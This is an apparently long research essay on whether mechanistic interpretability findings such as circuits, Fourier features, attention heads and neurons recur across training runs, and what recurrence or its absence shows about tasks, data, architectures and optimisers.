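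Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, found rank-one matrices in a related analysis of networks that combine longer sequences of elements. They describe this as essentially equivalent to the claim about ρ-sets, which seems slightly overstated, because a rank-one matrix can use any pair of vectors, while a ρ-set is limited to a finite list. The theorems largely explain why every run shows the pattern that Chughtai and colleagues reported, but they don't yet explain why networks with relu neurons also settle on cosets.

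## Do runs agree because of the task, the data, the architecture or the optimiser?

He and colleagues use theorems to trace one recurring pattern to the way training changes the weights. Other patterns might recur because the task leaves no alternative, or because the data or the architecture favour them. Runs that differ only in their seeds share the same task, data, architecture and optimiser, so we can't tell from their agreement which of these is responsible.

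Such runs do provide an estimate of how often a component appears under one recipe, meaning one combination of task, data, architecture and optimiser. If a share q of all runs under that recipe would lack the component, the chance that n runs all contain it is (1 − q)ⁿ. The upper bound on q is the value that makes this chance 5 percent, which gives the earlier figures of 45 percent for five runs and 6 percent for 50. Lowering the bound to 1 percent takes 299 runs. These bounds do not apply to runs with a different optimiser or different data.

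### Why more seeds hardly help

Suppose a component appears in ten runs out of ten, and there are two possible explanations. Either the task requires the component, so every successful run must contain it, or the optimiser favours it, so 95 percent of successful runs with that optimiser contain it. Ten recurrences favour the first explanation by a factor of 1/0.95¹⁰, or about 1.7, which raises its probability from 50 to 63 percent if the two started out equally likely. If the optimiser produced the component every time, the factor would be 1, and running more seeds would not change the odds.

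Now suppose that the second explanation predicts the component in only 20 percent of runs with a different optimiser:

| Observation | Probability if the task requires it | Probability if the optimiser favours it | Shift toward the task explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 recurrences, same optimiser | 1 | 0.60 | 1.7 times |
| 50 recurrences, same optimiser | 1 | 0.08 | 13 times |
| 1 recurrence, new optimiser | 1 | 0.20 | 5 times |
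| 2 recurrences, new optimiser | 1 | 0.04 | 25 times |
| 1 successful run without it, new optimiser | 0 | 0.80 | Refutes it |

The percentages are made up, but they show why two runs with a new optimiser can provide better evidence than 50 repetitions with the old one. If the new optimiser favours the same component, though, the new runs are just more repetitions. Even when a recurrence is evidence against the optimiser being the cause, the data or the architecture could still be the cause.

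### Robustness analysis

Philosophers of science have argued about the same problem under the name "robustness analysis". In 1966, the biologist Richard Levins wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." Every mathematical model of a population rests on simplifying assumptions, but if models with different assumptions lead to the same result, the result probably doesn't depend on any one of those assumptions. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended the idea to any result that scientists reach by several independent means.

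Wimsatt also warned of pseudo-robustness, where the means of reaching a result only seem independent. His example was a set of models in which natural selection between groups of organisms was almost always a weak force. The biologist Michael Wade found that the models shared simplifying assumptions that worked against group selection, and in his experiments with flour beetles, group selection had a strong effect.

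Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober generalised the objection in 1993. They asked why a shared result should be true if all the models are false, since the agreement might only reflect something the models have in common. Levins replied that this is partly intended, because varying the simplifications shows which results follow from the realistic assumptions the models share. Scientists then need separate evidence for those assumptions.

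Later defenders argued that the models' simplifications are independent enough for their agreement to count as evidence. Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, replied that this argument needs a kind of probabilistic independence that is unattainable. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* concedes this point and accepts that agreement between models is not enough to show that a result is true. It maintains, however, that robustness still has epistemic benefits.

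Part of this dispute doesn't apply to training runs, because a run isn't a false description of something else. If 50 networks contain a component, that is a fact about those 50 networks. The objection does apply when researchers draw a conclusion about something outside those runs, such as what the task requires.

In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018), Schupbach argued for a standard more useful here, that a new test adds support if it can rule out a rival explanation that earlier tests had not ruled out. After Robert Brown saw particles from pollen jiggling in water in 1827, he could test whether they moved because they were alive by watching specks of rock, which also jiggled. Watching more pollen could not have settled this. In *Robustness Reexamined*, Harris (2025) argues that Schupbach's account has limits when the tests are models, but changing the optimiser is much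 closer to replacing pollen with rock.

### What a weight penalty favours

Networks trained on modular addition repeatedly learn Fourier features, which are weights that follow a sine wave across the input numbers. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* that, for one kind of network, these features follow from a preference for large margins.

A network's margin on one sum is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer. Its margin on a dataset is its smallest margin on any sum in the dataset. Scaling up all the weights increases the margin without changing any answer, so margins can be compared fairly only between networks with the same total weight size. An earlier theorem covers training that minimises the error plus a penalty on the size of the weights. As the penalty shrinks toward zero, the networks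 that minimise this total approach the largest possible margin.

Morwani and colleagues studied networks with one hidden layer, in which each neuron adds one number for each input and squares the result. They proved that if the modulus p is an odd prime and there are at least 4(p − 1) neurons, every network with the largest margin has two properties:

- Each neuron's weights are waves with a single frequency.
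- Each of the (p − 1)/2 possible frequencies appears in at least one neuron.

The task doesn't require waves, because a lookup table also solves it. For each pair of numbers (a, b), let s be 1 if the first input is a and 0 otherwise, and let t be 1 if the second input is b and 0 otherwise. One neuron adds (s + t)²/4 to the score of the correct answer for (a, b), and another subtracts (s − t)²/4. The total is st, which is 1 for that pair and 0 for every other. With two neurons for each of the p² pairs, the network answers every sum correctly, and none of its neurons concentrates on a single frequency.

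For p = 71, the modulus in the experiments, the largest possible margin is about six times the lookup table's at the same weight size, using Morwani and colleagues' measure of that size. So a small weight penalty favours the waves. But the lookup table would need 10,082 neurons and the trained networks had only 500, so the architecture had already ruled it out in those experiments. The theorem also covers networks wide enough for both solutions, where the margin decides between them.

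With squared neurons and the matching penalty, training approached the predicted margin, and almost every neuron settled on a single frequency. In networks with ReLU neurons and a standard penalty, which the theorem doesn't cover, the strongest frequency typically accounted for about 90 percent of the squared size of a neuron's input weights.

The theorem also conflicts with what Chughtai and colleagues saw, which shows that a recurrence rate under one training recipe is weak evidence about other recipes. The representation with 6 × 6 matrices never appeared in their 50 runs on S5, which puts a 95 percent upper bound of 6 percent on its frequency under their recipe. But Morwani and colleagues proved that every largest-margin network of the kind they studied with at least 1,190 neurons contains all the non-trivial representations of S5, including this one. Their trained network of 2,000 neurons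 matched the prediction, with more neurons for the larger representations. Chughtai and colleagues had used 128 ReLU neurons and a different penalty, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

The theorem describes the end of training, not how a network gets there. In *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), a similar network acquires Fourier features one at a time, with a plateau before each new one. If ordinary runs behave like this, two runs could learn different frequencies just because one stopped earlier.

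### What the optimiser favours

The margin theorem shows the effect of the penalty, since any optimiser that reached the minimum would find the same waves. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, isolate the optimiser's effect in deep linear networks, which only multiply their inputs by one matrix after another.

A linear network might have two separate paths, one for input x and one for input y. Each path multiplies its input by a first weight and then by a second, and the task requires the product of the two weights to be 4. One run might end with the weights 2 and 2 in both paths, so its hidden activity is (2x, 2y). Another might end with 1 and 4 in the first path and 4 and 1 in the second, so its hidden activity is (x, 4y). The outputs are identical, but the second run's hidden layer stretches y four times as much as x, so no rotation makes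 the two hidden layers match. The task has infinitely many such solutions, and almost any two of them differ in their hidden geometry.

Most networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a variant of it, which adjusts the weights in small steps, each based on a few examples. If the target answers in the data contain random noise, the steps never shrink to zero. In the simplest case, their average squared size in a path is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. This sum is 8 for the weights 2 and 2 but 17 for 1 and 4, which have the same product. To a first approximation, SGD behaves as if there were a small penalty on the size of its steps, so it tends towards the balanced pair. Ziyin and Chuang proved that minimising the error with this penalty leads all such networks to the same hidden geometry, up to rotation and overall scale, even if they differ in width and depth.

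The agreement disappears in gradient flow, an idealised version of training with infinitely small steps. Gradient flow never changes the difference between the squares of the two weights in a path. A path that starts with a difference of 15 ends with weights of 1 and 4, and one that starts with a difference of 0 ends with weights of 2 and 2. So two runs with different seeds can learn different geometries, although the task, the data and the architecture are the same as before.

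Ziyin and Chuang list weight decay as one thing that breaks the agreement, but in their example the two networks receive differently transformed inputs. With identical inputs, their formula gives both networks the same geometry. This is easier to reconcile with results from language models, where weight decay is associated with attention heads that recur more consistently across runs.

This is the clearest case of agreement that comes from the optimiser, but the proof relies on strong assumptions: the networks are linear, the noise in the answers is unrelated to the inputs, and training reaches the minimum of the approximate objective. Ziyin and Chuang also note that the similarity scores of real models are far from perfect.

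### Does a hard task force agreement?

In 2024, Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed the contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions to a harder task should be more alike. They wanted to explain why artificial networks resemble the brain, but the principle would also explain why training runs resemble each other. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turned it into theorems in *Contravariance Theory*.

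Their first theorem is that if the layers of two networks differ only by a linear map, their individual neurons match. A relu neuron's output bends where its summed input crosses zero. A linear map can stretch and mix the outputs, but it can't move a bend to different inputs. So if the two networks differ only by a linear map both before and after the relu, their bends must coincide, and so must the neurons that produce them.

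This only works for neurons that the network uses, which are those whose summed input crosses zero on some inputs and whose output affects the next layer. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by m, the smallest number of used neurons a layer needs to support a solution. If the layer has d neurons, at least a fraction m/d of them must have a match in the other network. For example, if the task needs at least 60 used neurons in a layer of 100, at least 60 percent of the layer must have a match.

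The second theorem shows that if two networks match up to a linear map at their final layer and have no redundant neurons, their earlier layers match neuron by neuron. The exceptions are special weight settings that have zero probability of being picked at random.

Networks A and B, the two solutions to XOR, show why having no spare neurons isn't enough to make the neurons match. Both networks use two hidden neurons, the fewest possible, and give the same outputs on all four inputs, but their neurons differ. The four inputs are too far apart to show where the bends are. At (0.5, 0.5), halfway between them, network A outputs 1 and network B outputs 0. With a richer set of inputs, either the networks would have had to agree there too, or we would have seen that they compute different functions.

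A match at the final layer also requires more than giving the same answers. The two clock-arithmetic runs with different frequencies choose the same answers but give the incorrect options different scores, and no linear map turns one run's scores into the other's. The theorem doesn't apply to them, so their different frequencies don't contradict it.

The condition is more plausible for language models, because they learn probabilities for the next word, and two models that had both learned the true probabilities would have matching outputs. In *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, Smith, Reddy and Schwab trained variants of a 1.7-billion-parameter language model that differed only in their starting weights, data order or data subset. The variants' outputs differed but became more similar during training. This brings the variants closer to meeting the theorem's condition,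 but it isn't evidence that their internal mechanisms match.

Nobody has measured how close trained networks come to having no redundant neurons. Yamins and Nayebi think m/d is often moderate or high in practice, because layers are fairly narrow for the range of things they must represent and performance keeps improving as models grow. But this improvement shows only that some of the extra neurons help. On small tasks, the deletions by Stander and colleagues and the neuron counts by Sager and colleagues are clear evidence of redundancy.

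Training also doesn't pick weights at random, so it could lead to the special settings that the second theorem excludes. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason to expect this, but leave the question open. I would worry more about tasks with a lot of symmetry.

 In modular addition, for example, training leads to nearly exact waves, which randomly chosen weights would almost never form.

The experimental evidence is mixed. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,400 recurrent networks trained on four tasks from neuroscience. Recurrent networks process a sequence by feeding their own activity back in at each step. Yamins and Nayebi cite the study as support for their view because harder tasks made the networks' activity over time more similar across seeds, even though the weights became more different.

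But recurrent networks can agree even when the task doesn't require it. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), researchers penalised new networks for resembling earlier ones. The new networks solved the same tasks with different dynamics, so the tasks didn't require the usual solution, which recurred because ordinary training favours it. Penalising similarity tests what a task requires more directly than adding more ordinary runs does.

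The principle also has a gap, because a few very different solutions can be more varied than many nearly identical ones (*Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, 2026). A harder task might eliminate a thousand variants of one solution and leave two solutions that have nothing in common. Runs would then split between the two, and a researcher who trained only a few networks might see just one.

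### Changing the data

The best example of agreement that comes from the data is how language models represent numbers. Many models give each whole number from 0 to 999 its own token and embedding. Researchers found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in these embeddings, and often took them as a sign that models learn useful facts about numbers, such as their last digit.

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found the same waves in every system it examined, including transformers, several other architectures and word embeddings that predate large language models. It also found them without any model, in a count of how often each number appears in the training text. People writing round numbers more often than others would explain this, because the count would then rise at every multiple of ten.

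They then tested whether a simple linear classifier could read a number's last digit from its embedding. They trained models with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of text and changed one part of the recipe at a time. On their scale, 0 is chance and 100 is perfect:

| Recipe | Waves? | Last-digit score |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with the Muon optimiser | Yes | 85.4 |
| Same, but with AdamW | Yes | 72.1 |
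| Same as the first, but at most one number in each training sequence | Yes | 45.0 |
| Same as the first, but with number sequences swapped between texts | Yes | 28.8 |
| Same as the first, but with random numbers drawn at their usual frequencies | Yes | About 0 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent architecture, with AdamW | Yes | About 0 |

The waves survived every change, even the one that kept only the overall frequency of each number, so those frequencies are enough to produce them. Without the count and the altered texts, the agreement between such different architectures would have looked like strong evidence that the models had all learned the same thing about arithmetic. This is a case of what Wimsatt calls pseudo-robustness, except that the agreement comes from the training text rather than from shared assumptions.

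The LSTM had stronger waves with a period of 10 than the transformer, but the classifier couldn't identify a number's last digit from the LSTM's embeddings. The waves reflect differences between average embeddings. Numbers ending in 3 can have a different average embedding from those ending in 4, even when the individual embeddings are so spread out that the two groups overlap. Fu and colleagues proved that a wave is necessary for the classifier to succeed but not sufficient.

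Whether a network learns a readable last digit depends on several parts of the training recipe at once. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, allowed the LSTM to learn one. The optimiser's effect depended on the architecture. Muon gave better results than AdamW for the transformer and for the newer recurrent design Gated DeltaNet (77.8 against 69.7), but slightly worse results for Mamba-2, another recurrent design (76.7 against 80.1). The optimiser therefore doesn't account for a fixed share of the agreement between runs.

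The way a task presents its numbers can determine whether runs agree. Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition, with two seeds for each of two optimisers. When the numbers had up to nine digits, the models processed them in blocks of three digits, and all the runs learned the same waves and readable last digits. When every number and sum fitted into one block, the results depended on the optimiser and the seed. With AdamW, only one of the two seeds learned to add pairs it had not seen in training.

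Their explanation is that splitting numbers into blocks turns addition into modular arithmetic. If the matching blocks of two numbers are 600 and 700, the model has to output 300 and carry 1, which is addition modulo 1,000. In the short version, no sum exceeds 999, so nothing wraps around. The short version also differs in having only about 500,000 distinct sums, each of which the model saw roughly a thousand times. But a further experiment supports their explanation, because models that added in base 10 learned remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, while models that added in base 15 learned them for 3, 5 and 15.

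The amount of data may matter as well as its content. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) found that language models and text-embedding models agree more about common words than about rare ones. The disagreement was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of a word's frequency, as it would be if each model were estimating the same thing from a limited sample. But common words differ from rare ones in other ways too, so a stronger test would vary how often the same words appear in training.

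### Changing the architecture

Making the same kind of network larger is a modest change of architecture. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) compared Pythia language models of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds per size, all trained on the same data. Trott looked for 1-back heads, which are attention heads that direct much of their attention to the previous token.

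Trott distinguishes several ways a finding could carry over from one model to another. Two models might have heads with the same function, for example, or the heads might develop at the same point in training, sit at the same depth or connect to similar components. The most striking similarity between 1-back heads was their timing. In all four model sizes, strong 1-back attention emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the strongest head's attention across all the models. The heads' positions varied much more, especially between sizes.

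So 1-back attention doesn't depend on one particular model size. The models still share their data, their general design and much of their training procedure, and any of these could determine when the heads emerge. Changing the number of tokens in each step would show whether they emerge after a certain number of steps or a certain amount of text.

1-back attention developed earlier and more steeply in larger models, and reached a higher peak. Part of the difference in peaks could come from Trott's scoring method, which took the maximum over all of a model's heads. Pythia-410M has 384 heads to Pythia-70M's 48, so it has more chances of a high score. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, and notes that this isn't enough to establish what they do.

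Kapoor and colleagues compared vision networks after each of the first ten epochs, or passes through the training images. Nearly all the eventual similarity between runs had appeared by the end of the first epoch, well before accuracy levelled off. They concluded that the agreement comes largely from the images and the architecture, not from the final solution to the task. This fits poorly with the contravariance principle, which implies that networks should become more alike as they get better at a hard task.

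However, a network learns much about its task in the first epoch, so early agreement could still come from the task. The architecture can't be the whole cause either, since untrained networks were much less alike. Training raised the average similarity, on the measure that allows rotations, by 145 percent in the earlier layers and 494 percent in the later ones. A direct test would train the same architecture on the same images with random labels. If the runs still agreed as much after one epoch, the correct labels could not be the reason.

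## Can a component found in only one run be a real cause?

Suppose someone trains fifty networks to compute XOR, and one run ends at network A while the other forty-nine end at network B. Only network A has a neuron that responds when both inputs are on. Deleting that neuron stops network A from computing XOR, regardless of how the other forty-nine networks work.

The general argument goes like this:

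1. A component helps to cause a network's output if changing the component would change the output.
2. What would happen after such a change depends only on the network's own weights and its input.
3. Other runs have weights of their own, which play no part in this network's computation.
4. So whether other runs contain the component makes no difference to whether it is a cause in this one.

Step 1 needs a correction for networks with backup components, but steps 2 and 3 are hard to deny.

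How often a component recurs depends on which runs researchers compare. An attention head in a network trained with Adam might have close counterparts in other Adam runs but none in AdamW runs. The choice of comparison runs doesn't change the head's effect on its own network's output.

A component found in only one run can be a real cause even on David Hume's view that a cause is something regularly followed by its effect. One run produces only one network, but that network can process millions of inputs, and intervening on the component can have the same effect on all of them. That regularity is enough to support a causal claim about that network.

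A better reply is that the evidence for such a component may be weak. Bali and colleagues warn that circuits nobody has checked across runs could be "stochastic artifacts". That could mean that training produced the circuit by chance, or that the analysis did. A circuit that training produced by chance is still a working part of the network. But if the analysis produced it, as may happen with SAE directions that change with the SAE's seed, the network may not contain the circuit at all. This risk is serious when researchers test thousands of candidates on a few prompts and report the best one. Failing to find the circuit in other runs would then be a reason for suspicion, but testing it in the same network on fresh prompts is a more direct check and doesn't require retraining.

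### Do unstable attention heads matter?

If only components that recur across runs affected a network's behaviour, deleting an unusual one should do little harm. Bali and colleagues tested something close to this on attention heads in small language models. They trained 24 designs from 50 seeds each, varying the number of layers (two, four or eight), the number of heads per layer (8 or 16), the optimiser (Adam or AdamW), and whether the network included the MLP layers that normally sit between attention layers. They also trained a 12-layer design the size of GPT-2 small from five seeds with each optimiser, for a total of 26 designs and 1,210 networks.

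For each design they chose one run as the anchor and scored the stability of its heads in four steps:

1. Feed the same prompt to the anchor and to a second run, and compute the cosine between the head's attention pattern and that of one head in the same layer of the second run.
2. Average this cosine over 100 prompts.
3. Do the same for every head in that layer of the second run, and keep the highest average.
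4. Repeat with every other run, and average the results.

If a head's best match scores 1.0 in 25 of the other 49 runs and 0.4 in the remaining 24, its stability is about 0.71. A head whose best match scores 0.71 in every run has the same stability, so stability doesn't measure the share of runs that contain the head. It is also easier for a head to score well if all the heads in its layer attend in similar ways, because any of them can serve as a match.

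In networks with eight layers and eight heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. The dip in the middle layers was larger in deeper networks, and it remained when a head could match heads in any layer. Heads in the middle layers were the least similar to other heads in their own layer, so part of the dip could come from having fewer near-matches.

To measure influence, Bali and colleagues set one head's output to zero in the anchor and recorded how much the model's perplexity rose on 100 prompts. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. They then correlated the heads' stability with these increases within each layer. The correlation tended to fall with depth, so unstable heads in later layers tended to have more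 influence relative to stable heads in the same layer.

The evidence for this trend is weak. Bali and colleagues describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy, and each comes from a single anchor run, although they had up to 50 runs they could have used to test deleting heads. With eight heads in a layer, a correlation must be above about 0.71 or below about -0.71 to be statistically significant. Bali and colleagues also suggest that the components most critical to performance may be the hardest to replicate. Comparisons within layers can't establish that, because a stable head in the first layer might matter more than any head in the sixth. Still, nothing in these results suggests that unstable heads have no effect.

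The comparison between Adam and AdamW also suggests that how consistently a head recurs across runs doesn't measure how much it contributes to prediction. Layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable, so the researchers replaced Adam without weight decay with AdamW and a weight decay of 0.1. Stability clearly improved in the attention-only designs and in the 8- and 12-layer designs with MLP layers. In the 12-layer comparison, AdamW also used twice the learning rate, so weight decay may not explain all of the improvement there. Perplexity on held-out text hardly changed, although we would expect the Adam networks to predict text less well if their less stable heads contributed less.

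### Circuits of different sizes

A stability score depends on how researchers match heads between runs. The number of components that a circuit needs doesn't, so it gives a cleaner comparison. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, measured this number in networks that solve the same task. (They are a different group from the He and colleagues who studied how networks learn group composition.)

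They first trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to read six bits and report whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. All 30 reached 100 percent accuracy. To find the units that carry this information, the researchers used interchange interventions. Here is one of them:

1. The network reads 100, which contains an odd number of 1s.
2. Separately, the same network reads 110, which contains an even number.
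3. The researchers take the first reading and replace the activity of some units with their activity from the second.
4. The network continues from there with three more bits, 010.

Without the replacement, the network would have counted two 1s and answered "even". If the replaced units carry the odd-or-even information, it should instead continue as if it had read 110, count three 1s and answer "odd".

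He and colleagues calculated the success rate of every possible set of units over all 512 combinations of bits. Replacing no units succeeds about half the time, because in half the combinations both readings are odd or both are even. They defined the circuit size as the number of units in the smallest set that succeeds more than 90 percent of the time. The circuit size was 2 in ten networks, 3 in nineteen and 4 in one.

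The network that needs four units is a real example of a one-run finding. None of the other 29 networks needs that many, but the researchers tested every set of units on every combination of bits, so its rarity is no reason to doubt the result. However, the network may have a set of three units that falls just short of 90 percent, which would make it less unusual than it looks.

They then tested five language models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, trained at Stanford with the same recipe but different seeds. The task was again to name the recipient, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. A second prompt repeated Mary's name instead of John's, so its answer was John. The researchers replaced the outputs of some attention heads at the last token with the same heads' outputs on the second prompt, and counted a success if the model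 then preferred John.

| Seed | Best single head | Best pair | Best three heads | Heads needed for 90% | Heads needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

At the 90 percent threshold, the five runs agree surprisingly well. Each run needs two heads, and in each, exactly one of the 10,296 possible pairs is enough. That pair always has one head in the ninth layer and one in the tenth or eleventh. At the 95 percent threshold, two of the runs need a third head.

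OpenAI's GPT-2 small needs three heads even at the 90 percent threshold, and its best pair of heads succeeds only 46.6 percent of the time. We can't attribute this much bigger difference to the seed, because OpenAI trained its model on different text and the Stanford models also scale their attention scores differently.

The smallest set of heads that passes the test can leave out important ones. In OpenAI's model, that set consists of three heads that steer later heads away from the repeated name. It leaves out the later heads that copy the answer to the output, because changing the three earlier heads also changes what the later ones copy.

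### Why circuit size jumps

The split between two and three heads sounds like a difference in kind, but it can come from a small difference in success rate. Circuit size is a whole number, and it changes as soon as the best pair crosses the threshold. He and colleagues followed the model with seed 21 through the second half of its training:

| Training steps | Success rate of best pair | Heads needed for 95% |
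|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 95.8% | 2 |
| 250,000 | 93.7% | 3 |
| 300,000 | 94.4% | 3 |
| 350,000 | 94.0% | 3 |
| 400,000 | 96.3% | 2 |

Accuracy on the task stayed between 98.5 and 99.2 percent throughout, yet the circuit size of a single run changed as much as it differs between seeds. The success rates are more informative because the best pair's rate varied by 2.6 percentage points during this part of training but by 7 points across the five finished models. The seeds do seem to produce different circuits, but the circuits differ less than one would expect from the head counts.

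Claims that are close to a threshold are also expensive to test. Suppose a researcher wants to assert that some pair of heads succeeds more than 90 percent of the time, with at most a 5 percent chance of asserting this if it is false. He and colleagues proved that any test sure to reach the verdict when the claim is true needs, on average, at least

ln(1/0.05) / D

interventions. D is the information distance, which is the average amount of evidence that one intervention can provide against the nearest case in which the claim is false. If the best pair has success rate p and the threshold is t, then

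D = p ln(p/t) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − t)).

For seed 21, p is 0.963 and D is about 0.028, so the test needs at least 106 interventions. For seed 343, p is 0.905 and D is about 0.00016, so it needs at least 19,000. The same claim is true of both models, but the minimum number of interventions needed to establish it is about 180 times larger for seed 343. Near the threshold, D is proportional to the square of the gap between p and t, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of interventions needed. He and colleagues' test took a median of 528 interventions for seed 21 and 72,728 for seed 343.

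This supports the argument from causation, because everything in the formula is either a property of one network or the researcher's choice. Training a second network would provide no evidence about whether two heads are enough in the first.

Researchers usually test circuits much less carefully, measuring every candidate set on one batch of prompts and reporting the best. When He and colleagues simulated this method, it accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38 percent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 percent of the time with 2,000. A circuit that seems to exist in only one run could therefore be a measurement error, which researchers can address by doing more interventions on that run.

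### Components that recur but matter little

A component can also recur across runs but have little influence. For example, the sign representation did so in the group-composition networks. The evidence from language models is more mixed.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for neurons that respond to the same inputs across five models trained from different random seeds. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four, using 100 million tokens of text, and averaged the four correlations. They then subtracted the average obtained after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer, and called a neuron universal if the difference was above 0.5. In a medium-sized GPT-2 model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 percent) passed, compared with 4.16 percent in a small one.

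Most universal neurons had a clear interpretation. Some respond to a particular letter of the alphabet, and one responds when the previous token contains a comma. Universal neurons also tended to have large weights, which suggests that they are useful, since weight decay penalizes large weights.

But many seemed to be duplicates. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text. If they all contributed equally to the same function, each would account for less than 1 percent of the effect, and deleting any one would hardly matter. Some could be left over from earlier in training and no longer do anything. However, very few of the duplicates had nearly identical weights, so the researchers think it more likely that they respond differently to rarer features or average out each other's errors.

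They also found a neuron that has almost no direct effect on which token the model favours. Its large output makes the final normalisation step shrink everything else, which leaves the model less certain. A researcher who measured only direct effects would have dismissed this neuron.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) studied the same five Stanford models as He and colleagues. After 300,000 training steps, about 5.7 percent of the neurons, or roughly 2,100 per model, were universal. Setting all of these to zero at once changed the models' predictions substantially, while setting non-universal neurons to zero changed them very little. This suggests that neurons that recur across runs matter a good deal on average.

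The comparison is hard to interpret, though. Nandan and colleagues describe it as deleting all the non-universal neurons, which would be about 94 percent of the total. A language model probably could not lose that many with so little harm, so they may have deleted a smaller set, in which case the result depends on how they chose it. Deleting universal neurons also did far more damage in the first layer than in deeper ones. The group result would look the same even if many individual universal neurons contributed almost nothing.

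*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports attention heads that have large individual effects and recur across models. Deleting one head in the second layer of Llama 3.1 8B often made the model repeat a single sentence of its reasoning on maths problems. It also made the model answer every question in one programming set with the same function for checking whether a number is prime. All the Llama models in the study and two Qwen models had heads of this kind, usually in the first or second layer and among the last heads of that layer. The order of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so unrelated training runs shouldn't agree on it. The shared position may mean that some of these models inherited weights from others and so are not independent repetitions.

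### Backup components

Most of these studies rely on deletion, which can miss a cause. Suppose that head X adds 3 points to the score of the correct answer. Head Y adds nothing while X is active, but adds 2.5 points when X is silent:

| Deleted | X adds | Y adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| X | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Y | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Deleting X lowers the score by only half a point, although X supplied all three points in the intact network. Philosophers call this preemption. In the standard example, two people throw rocks at a bottle, and the first rock shatters it. The first rock caused the bottle to break, even though the second would have broken it if the first had missed.

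The first step of the argument from causation therefore needs a correction. X is a cause if changing it, while keeping Y as it was in the intact network, would change the output. This condition still refers to only one network, so the rest of the argument holds.

This happens in real language models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes experiments on factual recall in which deleting one attention layer made another increase its contribution. Earlier research had found similar backup heads in GPT-2 small. The effect is surprising because nobody deletes layers in normal use, so the backup looks like a waste of parameters. By the corrected test, the original layer is responsible for the output in the intact network, and the compensating layer becomes responsible only after the deletion.

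*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures how complete the compensation is. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to a token's score without passing through later components. If nothing compensated, removing the head would lower the score by that amount, so any shortfall in the drop is self-repair. In the example above, the direct effect is 3, the drop is 0.5 and the self-repair is 2.5. The paper tested each head in Pythia-1B on the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete.

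Self-repair could explain part of what Bali and colleagues found, because it is common in the later layers, where unstable heads seemed relatively influential. A head that resembles others in its layer is easier to match across runs, and the others may also be better able to replace it, so deleting it might do little harm. Unstable heads would then look more influential because they lack backups, even if they contribute no more in the intact network. Measuring each head's direct effect as well as the rise in perplexity would help to separate these explanations.

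Deletion can also exaggerate a component's role. Setting its output to zero may put later layers in a state that never occurred in training, and this may cause the damage. Interchange interventions reduce this problem by substituting activity that the component produces on another input. They also work better when there are backups, because a set of heads passes the test only if swapping its activity changes the model's answer despite whatever the other heads do.

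### Predictions about other networks

A finding from one run is very weak evidence about the next run. By the formula used earlier for recurrence, a component found in the only run examined could be missing from as many as 95 percent of future runs. If researchers have examined 50 runs and found the component in one, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of future runs that contain it is about 9 percent.

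A prediction based on one of the GPT-2 models can fail in another. In the model trained with seed 81, replacing two particular heads redirects the model's answer 97.5 percent of the time. Someone who had studied only that model might expect some pair of heads to work about as well in the others. The best pair works 90.5 percent of the time with seed 343, but less than half the time in OpenAI's model.

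The heads' positions don't carry over between seeds either. One of the two heads is the sixth in the eleventh layer with seed 81, but the first in that layer with seed 343. A tool that monitors particular heads would need new interventions after every retraining to locate them. Training the same network further can also change the result, as it did with seed 21.

A finding from one run does not show what a task requires. A four-unit circuit explains how one recurrent network keeps track of odd and even, but ten other networks do the same job with two units.

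## What does it show when an analysis tool gives different answers on each run?

Researchers who train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) twice on the same language model can get two different lists of features. Because they reran only the tool, the disagreement must come from the tool's random choices, its settings or the data it processes. Both lists may be incomplete, so they can differ without either containing a false entry. Differences between retrained networks, such as which attention heads mattered in the Stanford models, may instead lie in the networks' mechanisms.

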